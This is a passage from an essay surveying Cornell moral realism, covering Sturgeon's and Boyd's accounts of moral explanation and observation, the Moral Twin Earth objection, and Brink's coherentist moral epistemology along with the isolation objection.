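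Woodworth's case shows how hard this requirement is to meet. Saying that he was vain and indecisive, did not follow through on his commitments, and didn't care what happened to the people he was supposed to help seems to explain his behavior completely. Adding that he was no damned good seems to explain nothing more. A critic can likewise say that Hitler's racism, paranoia and megalomania explain his actions, and that the suffering slavery caused explains the opposition to it. The philosopher Brian Leiter adds that calling Hitler depraved only restates what needed explaining.

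Sturgeon replies that Hitler's depravity and his beliefs and desires are not competing explanations. His depravity consisted in having those beliefs and desires, so anyone who cites them is already citing his depravity. A text from Pomona College compares this claim to "water is H2O," which looks like a definition but which people discovered and could have been wrong about. Saying that H2O rusted a gate doesn't refute someone who says that water did.

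The comparison works best if each moral property is identical to some natural property that we can also describe in nonmoral terms. For instance, if the right act is simply the one that best satisfies people's preferences, we need no separate argument for including rightness in our explanations, because preferences already explain a great deal. But Sturgeon and the other Cornell realists did not want to reduce moral properties to natural ones described in nonmoral terms. They held that natural facts make up moral facts, as physical facts make up psychological ones, but that we cannot replace the moral terms with nonmoral ones. They therefore had to show that moral explanations could be worth having even when we know the underlying natural facts.

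### Pain, DNA and oppression

Other sciences also use explanations like this. A person takes her hand off a hot stove because it hurts. A neuroscientist might explain the same movement by describing which nerve cells fired, but few people would conclude that the pain explained nothing. Pain is also useful in explanations because it can have different physical bases in different creatures. Field (2010), in *Can Program Explanation Confer Ontological Rights for the Cornell Realist Variety*, describes how the philosopher Hilary Putnam used this possibility to argue that pain is not one type of brain state. A description of human nerve cells would leave out the pain that an injured human and an injured alien have in common.

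Cornell realists think moral properties are similar. An act can be wrong because it is a theft, a lie or an unprovoked attack, and these share no obvious nonmoral feature that makes them all wrong. David Brink's example is that racial oppression caused political instability and protest in apartheid South Africa. Other governments have oppressed people by other means, and "oppression" may pick out a pattern that we would miss if we only listed each country's laws and police actions. Sayre-McCord similarly claims that honesty and kindness lead people to trust and befriend those who have them.

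Leiter objects that people trust somebody because they perceive that person as honest, and that actual honesty adds nothing to the explanation. People do trust a good confidence trickster, which supports his point. But people often perceive someone as honest because that person is honest. Likewise, the existence of racial oppression in South Africa is a natural explanation of why people thought it existed.

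Alexander Miller argues that we rely on moral explanations only because our knowledge is limited, and that someone who knew all the underlying physical facts could do without them. Field defends this conclusion, but Sturgeon had already objected to arguments of this kind. If a complete physical description makes moral facts unnecessary, he argued, it makes psychological states and DNA unnecessary too. Few of his critics want to give those up.

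This seems to me a good answer to the claim that lower-level facts always do all the explaining.

It doesn't show that moral facts are among the higher-level facts worth keeping. To show that, we would need an explanation that gets worse when we remove the moral part.

Cline doubts that the best examples pass this test. Philosophers call "oppressive," "kind" and "honest" thick terms because they seem to both describe and evaluate, while thin terms such as "good" and "wrong" only evaluate. Cline draws on Pekka Väyrynen's view that people convey the evaluation when they use a thick term, because speakers and listeners usually share the same values, but that the evaluation isn't part of the term's meaning. A supporter of apartheid could then agree that the state oppressed black South Africans and that this caused protests, without agreeing that anything was bad. Oppression would still explain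 the protests, but the explanation would no longer be a moral one. Cornell realists would have to use thin terms instead, and "people protested because apartheid was wrong" is a less convincing explanation. Cline admits that Väyrynen's view is controversial, and the objection fails if calling something oppressive already implies that it is bad.

Even a successful moral explanation might not establish realism. Sinclair argues that expressivists, who think moral judgments express attitudes, can accept such explanations too, so we can't use them to decide between expressivism and its rivals.

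### Evidence from causes and evidence from effects

Viggiano (2007), in *Moral Explanations and Ethical Naturalism*, restates Harman's challenge in a way that doesn't depend on the counterfactual test. Suppose two physicists disagree about whether a gas emits protons under certain conditions. One of them can't settle the matter by pointing out that the gas is under those conditions, since they disagree about what happens then. They need to look for an effect of protons, such as a trail. But when we judge that burning a cat is wrong, we seem to go by the features that make it wrong, such as the pain, and not by any effect of its wrongness. Pointing to the pain won't help if someone doubts that causing an animal pain is wrong.

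Observation can still affect moral arguments. In one of Viggiano's examples, psychologists test the children and find that burning the cat has made them less sensitive to human pain. This finding gives a new reason to condemn what they did, but only to people who already think it wrong to dull one's sensitivity in this way. And the loss of sensitivity is part of what makes the act wrong, not an effect of its wrongness.

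Viggiano thinks naturalists can meet the challenge, but only if moral facts have effects by which we can detect them. Sturgeon's slavery example offers a possible effect of this kind. If slavery's badness helped to cause the movement against it, a historian might treat the movement's growth as a sign of how bad slavery was, much as a physicist treats a trail as a sign of a proton. The historian would first have to rule out other causes, such as economic change or a new religious movement, and show that slavery's badness explained something these other causes did not.

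McGrath (2021), in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, rejects the assumption behind this requirement. In her view, an observation can confirm a fact that doesn't explain it, so even realists who think moral facts cause nothing can hold that moral claims can be confirmed empirically. For example, we reason from cause to effect when we see a flame under a pot and conclude that the water will boil, even though the boiling doesn't explain the flame. Perhaps we can reason similarly from an animal's pain to the wrongness of causing it.

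However, we trust the flame as a sign because people have often seen both the flame and the boiling water, and so know that they go together. If wrongness has no effects, we can't check in the same way that it goes together with pain. McGrath may be right that observations can confirm moral claims, but we would still need another reason to trust the principle that connects them.

David Enoch, a realist who thinks moral facts are not natural facts, rejects the demand for explanation altogether. He argues that we can be justified in believing in facts about what we should do because we can't deliberate without them. Someone who agonizes over whether to report a friend's crime has to assume that there is an answer. This may be a good reason to believe that such answers exist, but it gives no reason to think that the person's intuition is evidence of which answer is right.

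*Making Sense of Explanatory Objections to Moral Realism* goes further. It examines several reasons for demanding that moral facts explain something, and concludes that none of them reveals a special problem for realism. That may be true of realism as a view about what exists. But a realist who also wants intuitions to be evidence, as the physicist's thought is, must explain how the wrongness of burning a cat could affect what people think about it. Boyd tried to do this by describing how moral facts could come to influence people's beliefs about them.

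## 1982 to 1988: Boyd on observation and trained judgment in ethics

Boyd wrote *How to be a Moral Realist* in 1982 and published it in 1988. He had presented an early version in 1977, the year Harman published the case of the burning cat. Boyd sought to explain why scientific methods work and then asked whether the same explanation could hold in ethics. He wanted to show that someone who accepts a realist view of science has no good reason to find moral realism incredible, but he did not claim that this proved moral realism.

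### A lucky guess about matter

Scientific realists think that science gives roughly accurate knowledge of things nobody can observe directly, such as atoms, and that what these things are like is largely independent of what scientists believe. Boyd defends this view by pointing out how heavily scientists rely on the theories they already hold. These theories affect what scientists see in an X-ray, which experiments they choose, how they design them, and which new ideas they take seriously. For example, chemists who learn that a powder absorbs water from the air start drying it before they weigh it.

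If the theories were badly wrong, relying on them should make science worse, because they would lead to badly designed experiments and so to further mistakes. But science has been very successful, and Boyd thinks the only plausible explanation is that its theories have been roughly true in the respects that matter. Roughly true theories help scientists make fairly reliable measurements, which they use to improve the theories, and the better theories help them measure more accurately.

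This process needs a roughly true theory to begin with. In chemistry, this was the corpuscular theory of the seventeenth century, which held that matter consists of stable particles whose basic properties determine how substances behave. The theory was right about this and, in Boyd's view, wrong about almost everything else. But it pointed chemists in a useful direction, unlike an earlier tradition that treated substances as if they were partly alive.

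People arrived at the corpuscular theory by guessing that matter worked like machines, which they understood fairly well. Reasoning by analogy is not generally reliable unless we already know which similarities matter, so the guess could easily have been wrong. Boyd therefore describes the theory as the beginning of rational method in chemistry rather than a result of it.

The usual defense of theory-laden observation is that dependence on theory is often harmless. Boyd goes further, arguing that it improves a method when the theory is roughly true, though not when the theory is false, as in astrology. So a moral realist who borrows his account has to show that people's early moral beliefs were more like the corpuscular theory than like astrology.

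Scientists also rely on hunches. An experienced physicist may feel sure that an experiment won't work before she can say why. Textbook authors call this "physical intuition," and students develop it by learning theory, working through standard examples and handling equipment. Boyd calls such hunches trained judgments. They resemble perception because the physicist doesn't reach them entirely by explicit inference. But they are reliable only if the theories behind her training are roughly true. Sometimes they reflect a better understanding than anyone has yet put into a theory.

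In *Science, Ethics and Observation*, Lenman (2013) compares the hunches that a chemistry professor, a philosopher and a Stone Age hunter-gatherer might have about a new chemical hypothesis. The professor's hunches are worth much more because of the professor's training. But somebody eventually has to test the hypothesis, and the training deserves trust only because earlier chemists tested what they went on to teach.

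### What plays the part of observation

Boyd lists five conditions that an account of morality must meet before a realist can defend it in the same way. Moral reasoning must have started from roughly true moral beliefs, and something in ethics must play the part that observation plays in science. The other three conditions concern moral words. There must be reason to think that the definition of "good" depends on what goodness is like, not on convention, just as the definition of "water" depends on what water is like. Goodness must have some influence on how people use the word "good." And if it is sometimes unclear whether the word applies, the nature of the subject must be the reason.

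Boyd states the claim that moral intuitions play the part in ethics that observations play in science only as part of a challenge to moral realism, though people often mistake it for a summary of his own view. If ethics rested on intuitions while science rested on observations, critics would be right that the two subjects had different foundations.

Boyd asks what plays the part of observation in ethics and answers, "Observation." If goodness is a natural property, we should expect to study it as we study other natural properties. For Boyd, moral intuitions are trained judgments, like a physicist's hunches, and they "do not substitute for observations."

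Besides looking and listening, psychologists and historians learn about people by introspection and by using sympathy and trained judgment to understand others. Boyd counts these methods as observation too when they are generally reliable. A teacher who notices that a quiet pupil is lonely has made an observation in this sense. So has a man who realizes that he was happier when he had colleagues to work with.

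In the hospital cases, someone who saw the healthy man's family learn of his death, or other patients become afraid of their doctors, would be making observations that bear on whether the killing was wrong. The immediate verdict that the doctor must not kill him is different from these observations, and it is only as trustworthy as the moral understanding that produced it.

This makes intuitions easier to defend. A realist no longer needs to say that people have a special faculty for perceiving wrongness, and can now answer Brandt's complaint that nobody had given a reason to think firmly held moral beliefs were credible. On Boyd's account, an intuition is credible if the beliefs that trained it are roughly true and people have corrected them in light of experience. But someone who grew up believing that some castes are impure also has trained judgments and may make them just as quickly and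 confidently, so we can't tell which training to trust by examining the intuitions themselves.

Observing and judging are also hard to separate on Boyd's view, because he allows trained judgment to play a part in observing other people. Suppose a visitor to a prison sees a guard humiliate an inmate and realizes that the inmate is ashamed and frightened. Boyd would count this as an observation. Whether the visitor has also observed something bad depends on what badness is. If badness consists partly in people being ashamed and frightened, then the visitor has seen part of what is bad, just as anyone who sees water sees H2O.

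### Goodness as something like health

Boyd therefore needed an account of goodness that allowed people to observe it. He treated goodness as what he called a homeostatic property cluster, a group of properties that tend to occur together because some help to maintain the others or because an underlying mechanism maintains them all. The term draws on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps conditions such as its temperature steady.

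Boyd draws a parallel with health. Healthy people tend to sleep well, have plenty of energy and recover quickly from infections. These things go together because sleep helps the body fight infection and people sleep better when they aren't ill. A person can be healthy without all of them, and a dictionary can't settle exactly which ones count. Doctors have to find out, and what they find can be surprising. Someone who feels well may learn that he has dangerously high blood pressure. But if one person has a bad knee and another has mild asthma, there may be no fact about which of them is healthier, even if we knew everything about both.

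Boyd thinks goodness has the same structure. People have physical and medical needs. They probably also need love and friendship, cooperation with others, some control over their own lives, recreation, and the chance to enjoy and create art. Satisfying one of these needs in moderation tends to help satisfy others. People who work together often become friends, for example, and friends find it easier to work together. Social arrangements such as democracy, education and habits of mutual respect help keep these goods occurring together. For Boyd, this cluster of goods and the mechanisms that maintain it define moral goodness. An action, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it helps satisfy the needs or strengthen those mechanisms.

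Boyd calls this view homeostatic consequentialism. Like utilitarians, he judges actions by their results, but he counts several goods. The needs he has in mind are those of a whole society, so the theory doesn't imply that people should look after only themselves. He mentions only human needs, so he would have to extend the theory to explain why burning a cat is wrong apart from any effect on people.

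What people need and what helps them get it are empirical questions, and Boyd thinks history has provided experiments that help answer them. People could not explore their need for art until some societies had enough leisure to produce it. They could not understand how democracy helps satisfy their other needs until the first limited democracies existed. He thinks people could see how morally peculiar slavery was only after learning from those democracies. Writing in 1982, he also thought socialist societies were only beginning to provide the data needed to judge the effects of equality.

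These experiments have no control groups. A country that becomes democratic may also be getting richer and better educated, and a historian has to work out which change had which effect. Boyd admits that the experiments are "messy" and that class interests distort how people interpret them. As he says, the same is true of much social science, so this is no special objection to ethics. A harder problem is that two historians could agree about everything democracy did for people's lives and still disagree about how much it matters that people govern themselves. More evidence about democracy's effects would not necessarily settle that disagreement.

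The comparison with health also affects how much weight to give intuitions about imaginary cases. In ordinary life the various goods tend to support each other, so moral theories that rank them differently usually recommend the same actions. Philosophers often invent cases in which the goods conflict, for instance by stipulating that the doctor's killing of the healthy man will save five lives and that nobody will ever find out. Boyd thinks that many contrived cases have no right answer, just as there may be no answer to whether a population halfway between two species belongs to one or the other. If so, conflicting intuitions about such a case do not show that there are no moral facts.

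Scientists also learn a great deal from artificial conditions, but they can observe what happens in them. A physicist can remove the air from a tube and watch how a feather falls. A moral philosopher who imagines that a killing stays secret, to find out whether it would still be wrong, can only consult a judgment trained on cases in which killings are usually discovered. That judgment may be unreliable when they aren't.

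### How needs could influence what people call good

Harman had asked for a mechanism by which the wrongness of an act could help cause someone to disapprove of it. Boyd offers one as part of his theory of how words refer to things. Roughly, a word refers to a kind of thing if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that kind. Using the word then gives people what he calls epistemic access to the thing.

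People had epistemic access to water long before they knew any chemistry. They could usually recognize it, they taught their children true things about it, and they could learn from others who knew more. So when people thought water was an element, they were still talking about H2O and had a false belief about it. Similarly, Newton's followers were talking about mass, although they were badly wrong about space and time.

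The causes that shape how people use the word "good" are familiar. People notice when they are hungry, lonely or under somebody else's control, and they complain. Other people sympathize, or see that a custom is making many people miserable, and some of them stop calling the custom good. If goodness consists in the satisfaction of human needs, then goodness influences how people use the word. Harman could object that the needs explain this without any appeal to goodness. Boyd can answer, as Sturgeon did about Hitler's depravity, that the two explanations don't compete. But this answer depends on goodness and the satisfaction of needs being the same thing.

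People have also held moral beliefs that had little to do with human needs. Boyd accepts that most people have probably believed that moral laws come from God and that, if his theory is right, they were very wrong. But nearly all biologists before Darwin thought God had designed each species, and they still learned a great deal about anatomy and animal behavior, which Darwin then used. People could likewise be wrong about where morality comes from and still be fairly reliable about what helps or harms human beings.

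The divine right of kings is a more difficult example, because the doctrine served the interests of kings and aristocrats. Boyd replies that it could do so only because people normally used the language of rights in connection with real needs. He makes the same point about racist research on intelligence, which could help to justify oppression only because "intelligence" already referred to something real. This explains how a word can keep its reference while powerful people misuse it. But to decide how far to trust the intuitions of people trained in a society's morality, we would also need to know how much of that training consists of such misuse.

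Boyd argues that ethics met the condition about a starting stock of true beliefs less accidentally than chemistry did. People were lucky that matter turned out to be enough like a machine for the corpuscular theory to be useful. But it was hardly luck that they could recognize many of their own and other people's basic needs, since both evolution and ordinary psychology would lead us to expect this. Boyd concludes that it is easier to explain how moral knowledge is possible than how scientific knowledge is.

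Boyd is probably right that people have always known a lot about what humans need. But knowing that a stranger is hungry is different from believing that his hunger matters. A raider who wants to starve a village into surrender also has to understand hunger. Evolution might therefore explain why people are good at detecting needs without explaining why their moral beliefs are true. Later critics of moral realism have used evolutionary explanations to argue that we shouldn't trust moral intuitions at all.

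### Does the defense assume what it defends?

At several points, Boyd's argument works only if his own theory of goodness is roughly right. If goodness were obedience to God, for example, people skilled at recognizing human needs might have started with mostly false beliefs about goodness.

Boyd considers this objection in an addendum to the paper. He replies that scientific realists are in the same position, since they can't explain how physicists detect electrons without using a theory of electrons. He thinks this is legitimate because the explanation is one part of a larger account of what people are investigating, how they learn about it and why they make mistakes. It isn't supposed to prove realism by itself. In his view, we should compare the whole realist account with a whole rival account and accept the better one.

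This is a reasonable reply, because a theory can fail to explain how anybody could know it. If a theory of light implied that human eyes are useless, we would have reason to doubt either the theory or our eyes. But in ethics the test may be too easy to pass. Someone who thinks goodness is obedience to God can say that God gave people consciences so that they would know what to do, and that sin explains their mistakes. This theory also explains how people could know it, and it is incompatible with Boyd's.

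Boyd also replies that a realist doesn't need to choose one moral theory first. We can take each theory that is plausible by current standards and ask how people would have acquired moral knowledge, and why they would have made mistakes, if that theory were true. He argues that the answers would largely agree. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant might both say, for instance, that people who defended slavery were misled by self-interest and by false beliefs about the people they enslaved. If the theories agree about enough such cases, we have some reason to be realists before we know which theory is correct. Boyd adds that most moral disagreements about actual cases come from disagreements about nonmoral facts, a claim that researchers later tried to test in the field.

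Agreement between moral theories is impressive when people reached the theories independently. But philosophers find a moral theory plausible partly because it fits their considered judgments, and they would have rejected one that defended slavery. So the theories may agree about slavery because philosophers used the same judgment to select them all.

Lenman raises a related problem about progress. In a 2003 paper, Boyd argued that moral words refer to whatever best explains the success of moral practice. Lenman asks us to imagine talking to Plato and Aristotle. If we told them about airplanes, computers and modern medicine, they would realize that our scientists must be right about something, even though they knew no modern physics. But if we told them that we had outlawed slavery and spread democracy, Aristotle, who approved of slavery, might not be impressed, and Plato, who hated democracy,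 might be appalled. If slavery and autocracy had spread instead, and people had come to approve of them, those people would also see their history as moral progress.

Boyd might answer that even Plato and Aristotle would be glad that far fewer children now die. But medicine and engineering seem to deserve most of the credit. To support moral realism, he would have to show that better moral beliefs also contributed, and that the result was an improvement by standards that people with very different moral beliefs could share.

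Lenman also thinks that Boyd expects too much of observation, which can't settle by itself whether goodness is the satisfaction of human needs, pleasure, or something else. Once we have decided that it is the satisfaction of needs, we can find out by observation which policies are good. Boyd's 2003 paper treated deciding what goodness is as a separate process, in which we satisfy ourselves that what we call good is something we really admire. Lenman replies that this sounds like the constructivist view that Boyd rejects, on which moral reasoning creates a moral outlook rather than discovering one. Deciding what goodness is is also where philosophers depend most on intuitions.

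A physicist's hunches are useful because other people can use observation to test the ideas they lead to. It's unclear which observation could refute an intuition about what goodness is, and this seems to be the most serious gap in Boyd's account.

Boyd does say, however, that it would count against his theory if human goods did not form a single cluster. There might be two or more stable ways to organize a society, each sacrificing something important, with no way to combine their advantages. For example, one society might offer security and close friendships but little freedom, while another offered freedom but left many people lonely. Boyd accepts that if human nature made this choice unavoidable, moral realism, as he defines it, would be false, which is why he describes his view as optimistic.

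### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed the best-known objection to Boyd's theory in a series of papers beginning in 1991. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers is a different chemical, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. The people there call it "water." Most philosophers agree that their word refers to XYZ while ours refers to H2O. If we say a glass of XYZ isn't water and they say it is, we don't disagree, because we are using the word for different things.

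On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" much as we do, to decide how to act, and they think what is right matters a great deal. But suppose the property that influences their use of the words, in the way Boyd describes, is following principles one could want everybody to follow, while on Earth it is producing the best results. Brogaard and Slote describe a meeting between Oscar, from Earth, and Twin-Oscar. A dictator is about to shoot ten people but will shoot none of them if you shoot one yourself. Oscar says it would be right to shoot one, and Twin-Oscar says it would not.

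Oscar and Twin-Oscar seem to disagree, but Boyd's theory seems to imply that they use "right" to refer to different properties. In that case both could be correct, like two people who say different things about "the bank" because one means the side of a river. In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, Horgan and Timmons (1996) conclude that Boyd's realism turns into a form of relativism. They call it chauvinistic because it ties the meaning of moral words too closely to one group's standards.

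They suspect the same thing happens on Earth. Putnam believed that governments should pay for schools and welfare, while a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick, thought this violated people's rights. Both were well informed and had thought hard about the question. If different properties influenced how each man used moral words, Boyd would have to say they were talking past each other.

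Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* (2018) applies the idea to a person's own intuitions. In the example, you are in the hospital after a spaceship crash, and pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley seems wrong to you. A nurse tells you that investigators have traced your ship to a planet where total happiness regulates the use of moral words. She assumes that the crash damaged your moral judgment. It would be odd to conclude that pushing the man must be right just because of where your ship came from.

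Boyd can partly answer this. Brogaard and Slote discuss a similar worry, that if history determines what moral words refer to, historians should settle moral disputes. They reply on his behalf that people never deliberately chose what to call "right." People's needs influenced how they used the word, mostly without their noticing. What people really need is itself an ethical question, and knowing which planet you came from would not answer it.

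Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, gives a more direct reply. On Boyd's theory, a word refers to a thing only if what causes people to use the word also helps them learn more about that thing over time. Väyrynen therefore argues that if people on the two planets kept reasoning about what is good and their views gradually converged, and not by luck, they were probably talking about the same property all along, and people on at least one planet had been mistaken about it. Boyd can then say that Oscar and Twin-Oscar really disagree.

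Suppose instead that the people on the two planets never came to agree, even without prejudice or bad luck. According to moral realism, at least one group would then not be getting closer to the truth about goodness. Väyrynen argues that there would have to be some reason for this. Perhaps the word "good" plays a different part in their lives, or one group started with too many false beliefs, or its methods of reasoning are unsuitable for the subject. But once we add one of these details, it is no longer obvious that the two groups mean the same thing by "good," and the objection depends on its being obvious.

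This shows that the original story left out something important, but it is less likely to persuade somebody who isn't already a realist. Horgan and Timmons think we can easily imagine two groups who reason equally well, use moral words for the same purposes and still end up with different theories. Väyrynen rules this out by assuming that there is a truth about goodness that at least one group is missing, which is what Horgan and Timmons doubt. Väyrynen also tries to show only that a theory with Boyd's requirement about learning can avoid the objection, not that the requirement is correct.

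Other naturalists deny that people must mean the same thing by their words to disagree. Elliott and Isserow (2024), in *Moral Kombat*, argue that disagreement depends on people's attitudes instead. If they are right, Oscar and Twin-Oscar could disagree about shooting the prisoner even if "right" refers to a different property on each planet. But this would not help Boyd to treat intuitions as evidence. Oscar's trained judgments would be evidence about one property and Twin-Oscar's about another, so neither could use the other's judgments to check his own.

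## 1984 to 2010: Brink's coherentism and the isolation objection

Boyd had tried to explain how people could come to hold roughly true moral beliefs. David Brink, another of the Cornell realists, wanted to explain what justifies holding them. He answered that moral beliefs are justified by fitting with each other and with everything else a person believes. This led him to treat moral judgments much more like perceptions than Boyd did.

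J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that there are no moral facts. He thought such facts would be unlike anything else in the universe, and that people would need an equally strange faculty to detect them. Brink replied in *Moral realism and the sceptical arguments from disagreement and queerness* (1984) that coherentism makes this faculty unnecessary. Historians and physicists justify their beliefs by showing how well they fit with other beliefs, and people can justify moral beliefs in the same way. Brink thought this kind of reasoning could also settle genuine moral disputes, at least in principle. He held that moral properties are as real as any others. Pomona College's *A Realist Reply* (2019) illustrates this by comparing being wrong with weighing ten pounds, although a weight can be checked with a scale.

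### No belief justifies itself

Brink set out the full theory in *A Coherentist Moral Epistemology* (1989), a chapter of his book *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics*. Earlier moral realists, from Samuel Clarke in the eighteenth century to Moore and Ross in the twentieth, were foundationalists, and Brink calls this combination of realism and foundationalism intuitionism. Many later philosophers found intuitionism mysterious and gave up moral realism along with it. Brink thought the fault lay with foundationalism, which he rejected for every subject. He considered intuitionism no less plausible than foundationalism about anything else.

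Brink argued that no belief justifies itself, because every belief depends on beliefs about other beliefs, which he calls second-order beliefs. This applies even to a belief that seems to need no further support, such as a woman's belief that it is raining when she looks out of the window. If somebody asks why her belief is likely to be true, she has to say what kind of belief it is and why beliefs of that kind tend to be true. She might say that she is looking through clean glass in daylight, and that what she sees in those conditions is usually there.

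A foundationalist can reply that a four-year-old at the same window also knows it is raining, although she has no opinion about whether eyesight is reliable. Brink's argument shows what an adult would have to say to defend the belief, but it is less clear that a person must already believe all this before seeing the rain can justify her belief.

If every belief needs support from others, the support must go round in a circle. Brink replied that people argue from one belief to the next only when they are answering a particular doubt, and that they then take most of their other beliefs for granted. A complete justification would show how well the belief fits with all their other beliefs at once. Silverstein (1994), in a review of *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics*, quotes him as saying that the degree to which a person is justified in holding a belief varies with the coherence of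 the whole set it belongs to.

Taken literally, this is too generous. An accountant may have a highly coherent set of beliefs and also believe that her lottery ticket will win. That belief belongs to the set but adds nothing to its coherence, and the rest of the set shouldn't justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* makes this point against theories that assess whole systems of belief. A coherentist needs to add that a justified belief must itself fit with the others.

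### How close Brink comes to moral observation

Someone might judge that a landlord wronged a tenant by evicting her the week she gave birth. If this person knows the facts, is calm, and has no stake in the building, then on Brink's account the judgment has some initial credibility, because we also believe that people judge better in these conditions. The belief about the rain got its credibility in the same way, from beliefs about daylight and clean glass. So a judgment's initial credibility depends on whether it fits second-order beliefs, not on whether it fits a moral principle.

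Brink also connected moral beliefs to people's other beliefs through explanation and testing. For example, he cited racial oppression to explain the unrest in South Africa. In science, a theory usually predicts something only in combination with further assumptions, such as assumptions about the instruments. When the prediction fails, scientists test each assumption again in other combinations to find out which is wrong. Moral claims can be tested similarly. Someone who thinks that people come to trust a just court, and that the court in her town is just, will expect the people there to trust it. If they don't, she has to give up one of the two beliefs, and she can look at other towns and courts to decide which.

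Brink therefore gives considered moral judgments the same sort of credibility as perceptual ones, and a similar role in testing theories. But he doesn't think a special moral sense produces them, and he doesn't exempt them from revision. If psychologists found that tired people judge landlords too harshly, a tired person's judgment of a landlord would lose some credibility.

Boyd instead counts the tenant's fear, or what happened to her and the baby afterwards, as what we observe, and treats the immediate verdict that the landlord wronged her as a trained judgment. If somebody doubted the verdict, Brink would first ask about the conditions in which whoever made it was judging. Boyd would ask what beliefs had trained the judgment and whether they were roughly true. That is a harder question, because a calm and well-informed person may have had bad training.

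Another view puts much more weight on intuitions than either of them. Sayre-McCord (1985), in *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, describes what he calls the natural model, on which intuitions are insights into moral reality and guide moral theory just as observational data guide science. If a person's intuitions support principles that contradict each other, she must conclude on this model that morality itself is inconsistent, whereas Brink's coherentism allows her to decide that one of the intuitions was mistaken.

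Sayre-McCord also gives a reason to distrust tidy moral theories. He calls a theory coherent if its principles never conflict, each is connected to the others by justification, and together they answer every moral question the theory recognizes. Utilitarianism meets these requirements easily because it has only one basic principle. But a theory can meet them without agreeing with a single intuition. He expects our intuitions to support conflicting principles, so anyone who insists on a coherent theory now will have to reject some of those intuitions. He even says that a theory's coherence is overwhelming evidence that it is wrong. Brink wanted coherence among all of a person's beliefs, including judgments about cases, which is much harder to achieve. Even so, it may sometimes be better to live with a conflict than to remove it too early.

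Silverstein's main complaint is that Brink never says what in ethics corresponds to observation. People who think moral judgments express commitments to act can also adjust their principles and their judgments to each other, demand consistency, and hope that everyone will eventually agree. That procedure alone therefore can't make ethics objective in the way that physics is. Its objectivity also depends on how particular judgments enter the procedure, which in science happens through observation. Silverstein argues that Brink needed a comparable test for moral judgments and did not come close to providing one.

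Moral philosophers test principles against imaginary cases like Room 306, while scientists need actual cases to test theirs. Brink explained this difference by saying that it would often be immoral or very difficult to produce the moral cases for real. Silverstein answers that chemists can't always produce the conditions they want either, but they don't treat an imagined result as data. He thinks that if moral claims state facts in the same way as scientific claims, moral philosophers should need actual cases too.

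A realist could reply that imaginary cases test general moral principles, because a true principle would hold in imaginary situations as well as real ones. This explains why an imaginary case could count against a principle, but not why a person's verdict on the case is likely to be right.

### The climber who went to the opera

The isolation objection is the most general problem for coherentism. Coherence is a relation among beliefs, so if the beliefs stay the same, they stay equally coherent whatever happens in the rest of the world.

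Alvin Plantinga gave an example in *Warrant: The Current Debate* (1993). Ric is sitting on a ledge halfway up a mountain. He believes that there is a cliff face opposite and a hawk gliding below him, and all his beliefs fit together well. Then a burst of radiation damages his brain, and his beliefs stop changing. His friends get him down and take him to the opera, hoping to shock him out of it. While the soprano sings in front of him, Ric still believes that he is watching a hawk. His beliefs are as coherent as they were on the mountain, but they no longer respond to his surroundings.

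People often confuse this objection with the weaker complaint that coherent beliefs may be false. Brink accepted that even a perfectly coherent set of beliefs could be wildly wrong, and he treated coherence as evidence of truth, not a guarantee. Every sensible theory of knowledge allows for mistakes. Ric's problem is different, because his beliefs would be cut off from the world even if they happened to be true. If there were a real cliff and a real hawk outside the opera house, he would be right about them only by luck. Similarly, a toy thermometer with 37 degrees painted on it is right about most healthy people, but its reading doesn't respond to their temperature.

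The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a companion to the isolation objection. For any coherent set of beliefs, there could be another that is equally coherent and incompatible with it. If coherence were enough for justification, people who held either set would be justified, and we could not tell from coherence which set was true.

The test needs adjusting for ethics. If it is wrong to torture people for fun, it probably couldn't have been right, so we can't ask whether our belief would have changed if the moral truth had been different. Instead, we can ask whether the process that produced the belief tends to produce true beliefs.

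Brink replied that moral beliefs are not isolated. They cohere with each other and with beliefs about people, institutions and the conditions of good judgment, and observation keeps changing those other beliefs. He also thought highly coherent sets of beliefs were unlikely to differ radically, since they all receive input from the same world.

However, a belief can respond quickly to observation and still be badly wrong about what matters. A man who thinks certain castes are impure sees a woman from one of them draw water from a well, and immediately judges that she has polluted it. If she had used a different well, he would have judged that one polluted instead. His neighbor, who thinks caste is nonsense, sees the same thing. The two men agree about where the woman went, but they can't tell from what they have seen whether it matters.

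Brink's reply therefore shows that moral beliefs have contact with the nonmoral facts. To answer the objection fully, he would also have to show that people have some contact with the truth about which of those facts matter morally. Boyd could say that the thirst and humiliation of a woman turned away from a well provide that contact. But this answer relies on Boyd's theory that goodness consists in satisfying human needs, which coherence did not establish.

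### BonJour's red book

Brink's theory owed a great deal to Laurence BonJour, whose *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) was an unusually careful attempt to give observation a role in coherentism. BonJour noticed that a belief can come to us without inference even if we need other beliefs to justify it. For example, you look at your desk and find yourself believing that there is a red book on it. BonJour calls such beliefs cognitively spontaneous, because you neither infer them nor decide to hold them.

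To justify the belief, you can reason that you have a spontaneous visual belief about a nearby object, that the light is good, and that beliefs of this kind are nearly always true in good light, so the book is probably there. Every step relies on other beliefs, so BonJour could remain a coherentist. But his account also let the world affect what you believe, because you don't choose which spontaneous beliefs you get. You may expect to see the red book and find that someone has taken it.

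BonJour then added the Observation Requirement. Roche explains in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* that a set of beliefs meets it only if it includes the belief that a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs are highly reliable. This helps to exclude the plot of a novel, which may be very coherent but which a reader has no reason to revise because of what she sees out of the window. BonJour argued that if a set of beliefs meets the requirement and stays coherent and stable over a long period, it is probably close to the truth. If our spontaneous beliefs had nothing to do with the world, we would expect them to keep conflicting with our other beliefs.

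Ric fails this test because he gets no new spontaneous beliefs. The man at the well seems to pass it. His moral judgments are spontaneous, he believes they are reliable, and they may fit his principles all his life. But we can explain this stable agreement without supposing that the judgments are true, because the people who taught him the principles also taught him what to find disgusting.

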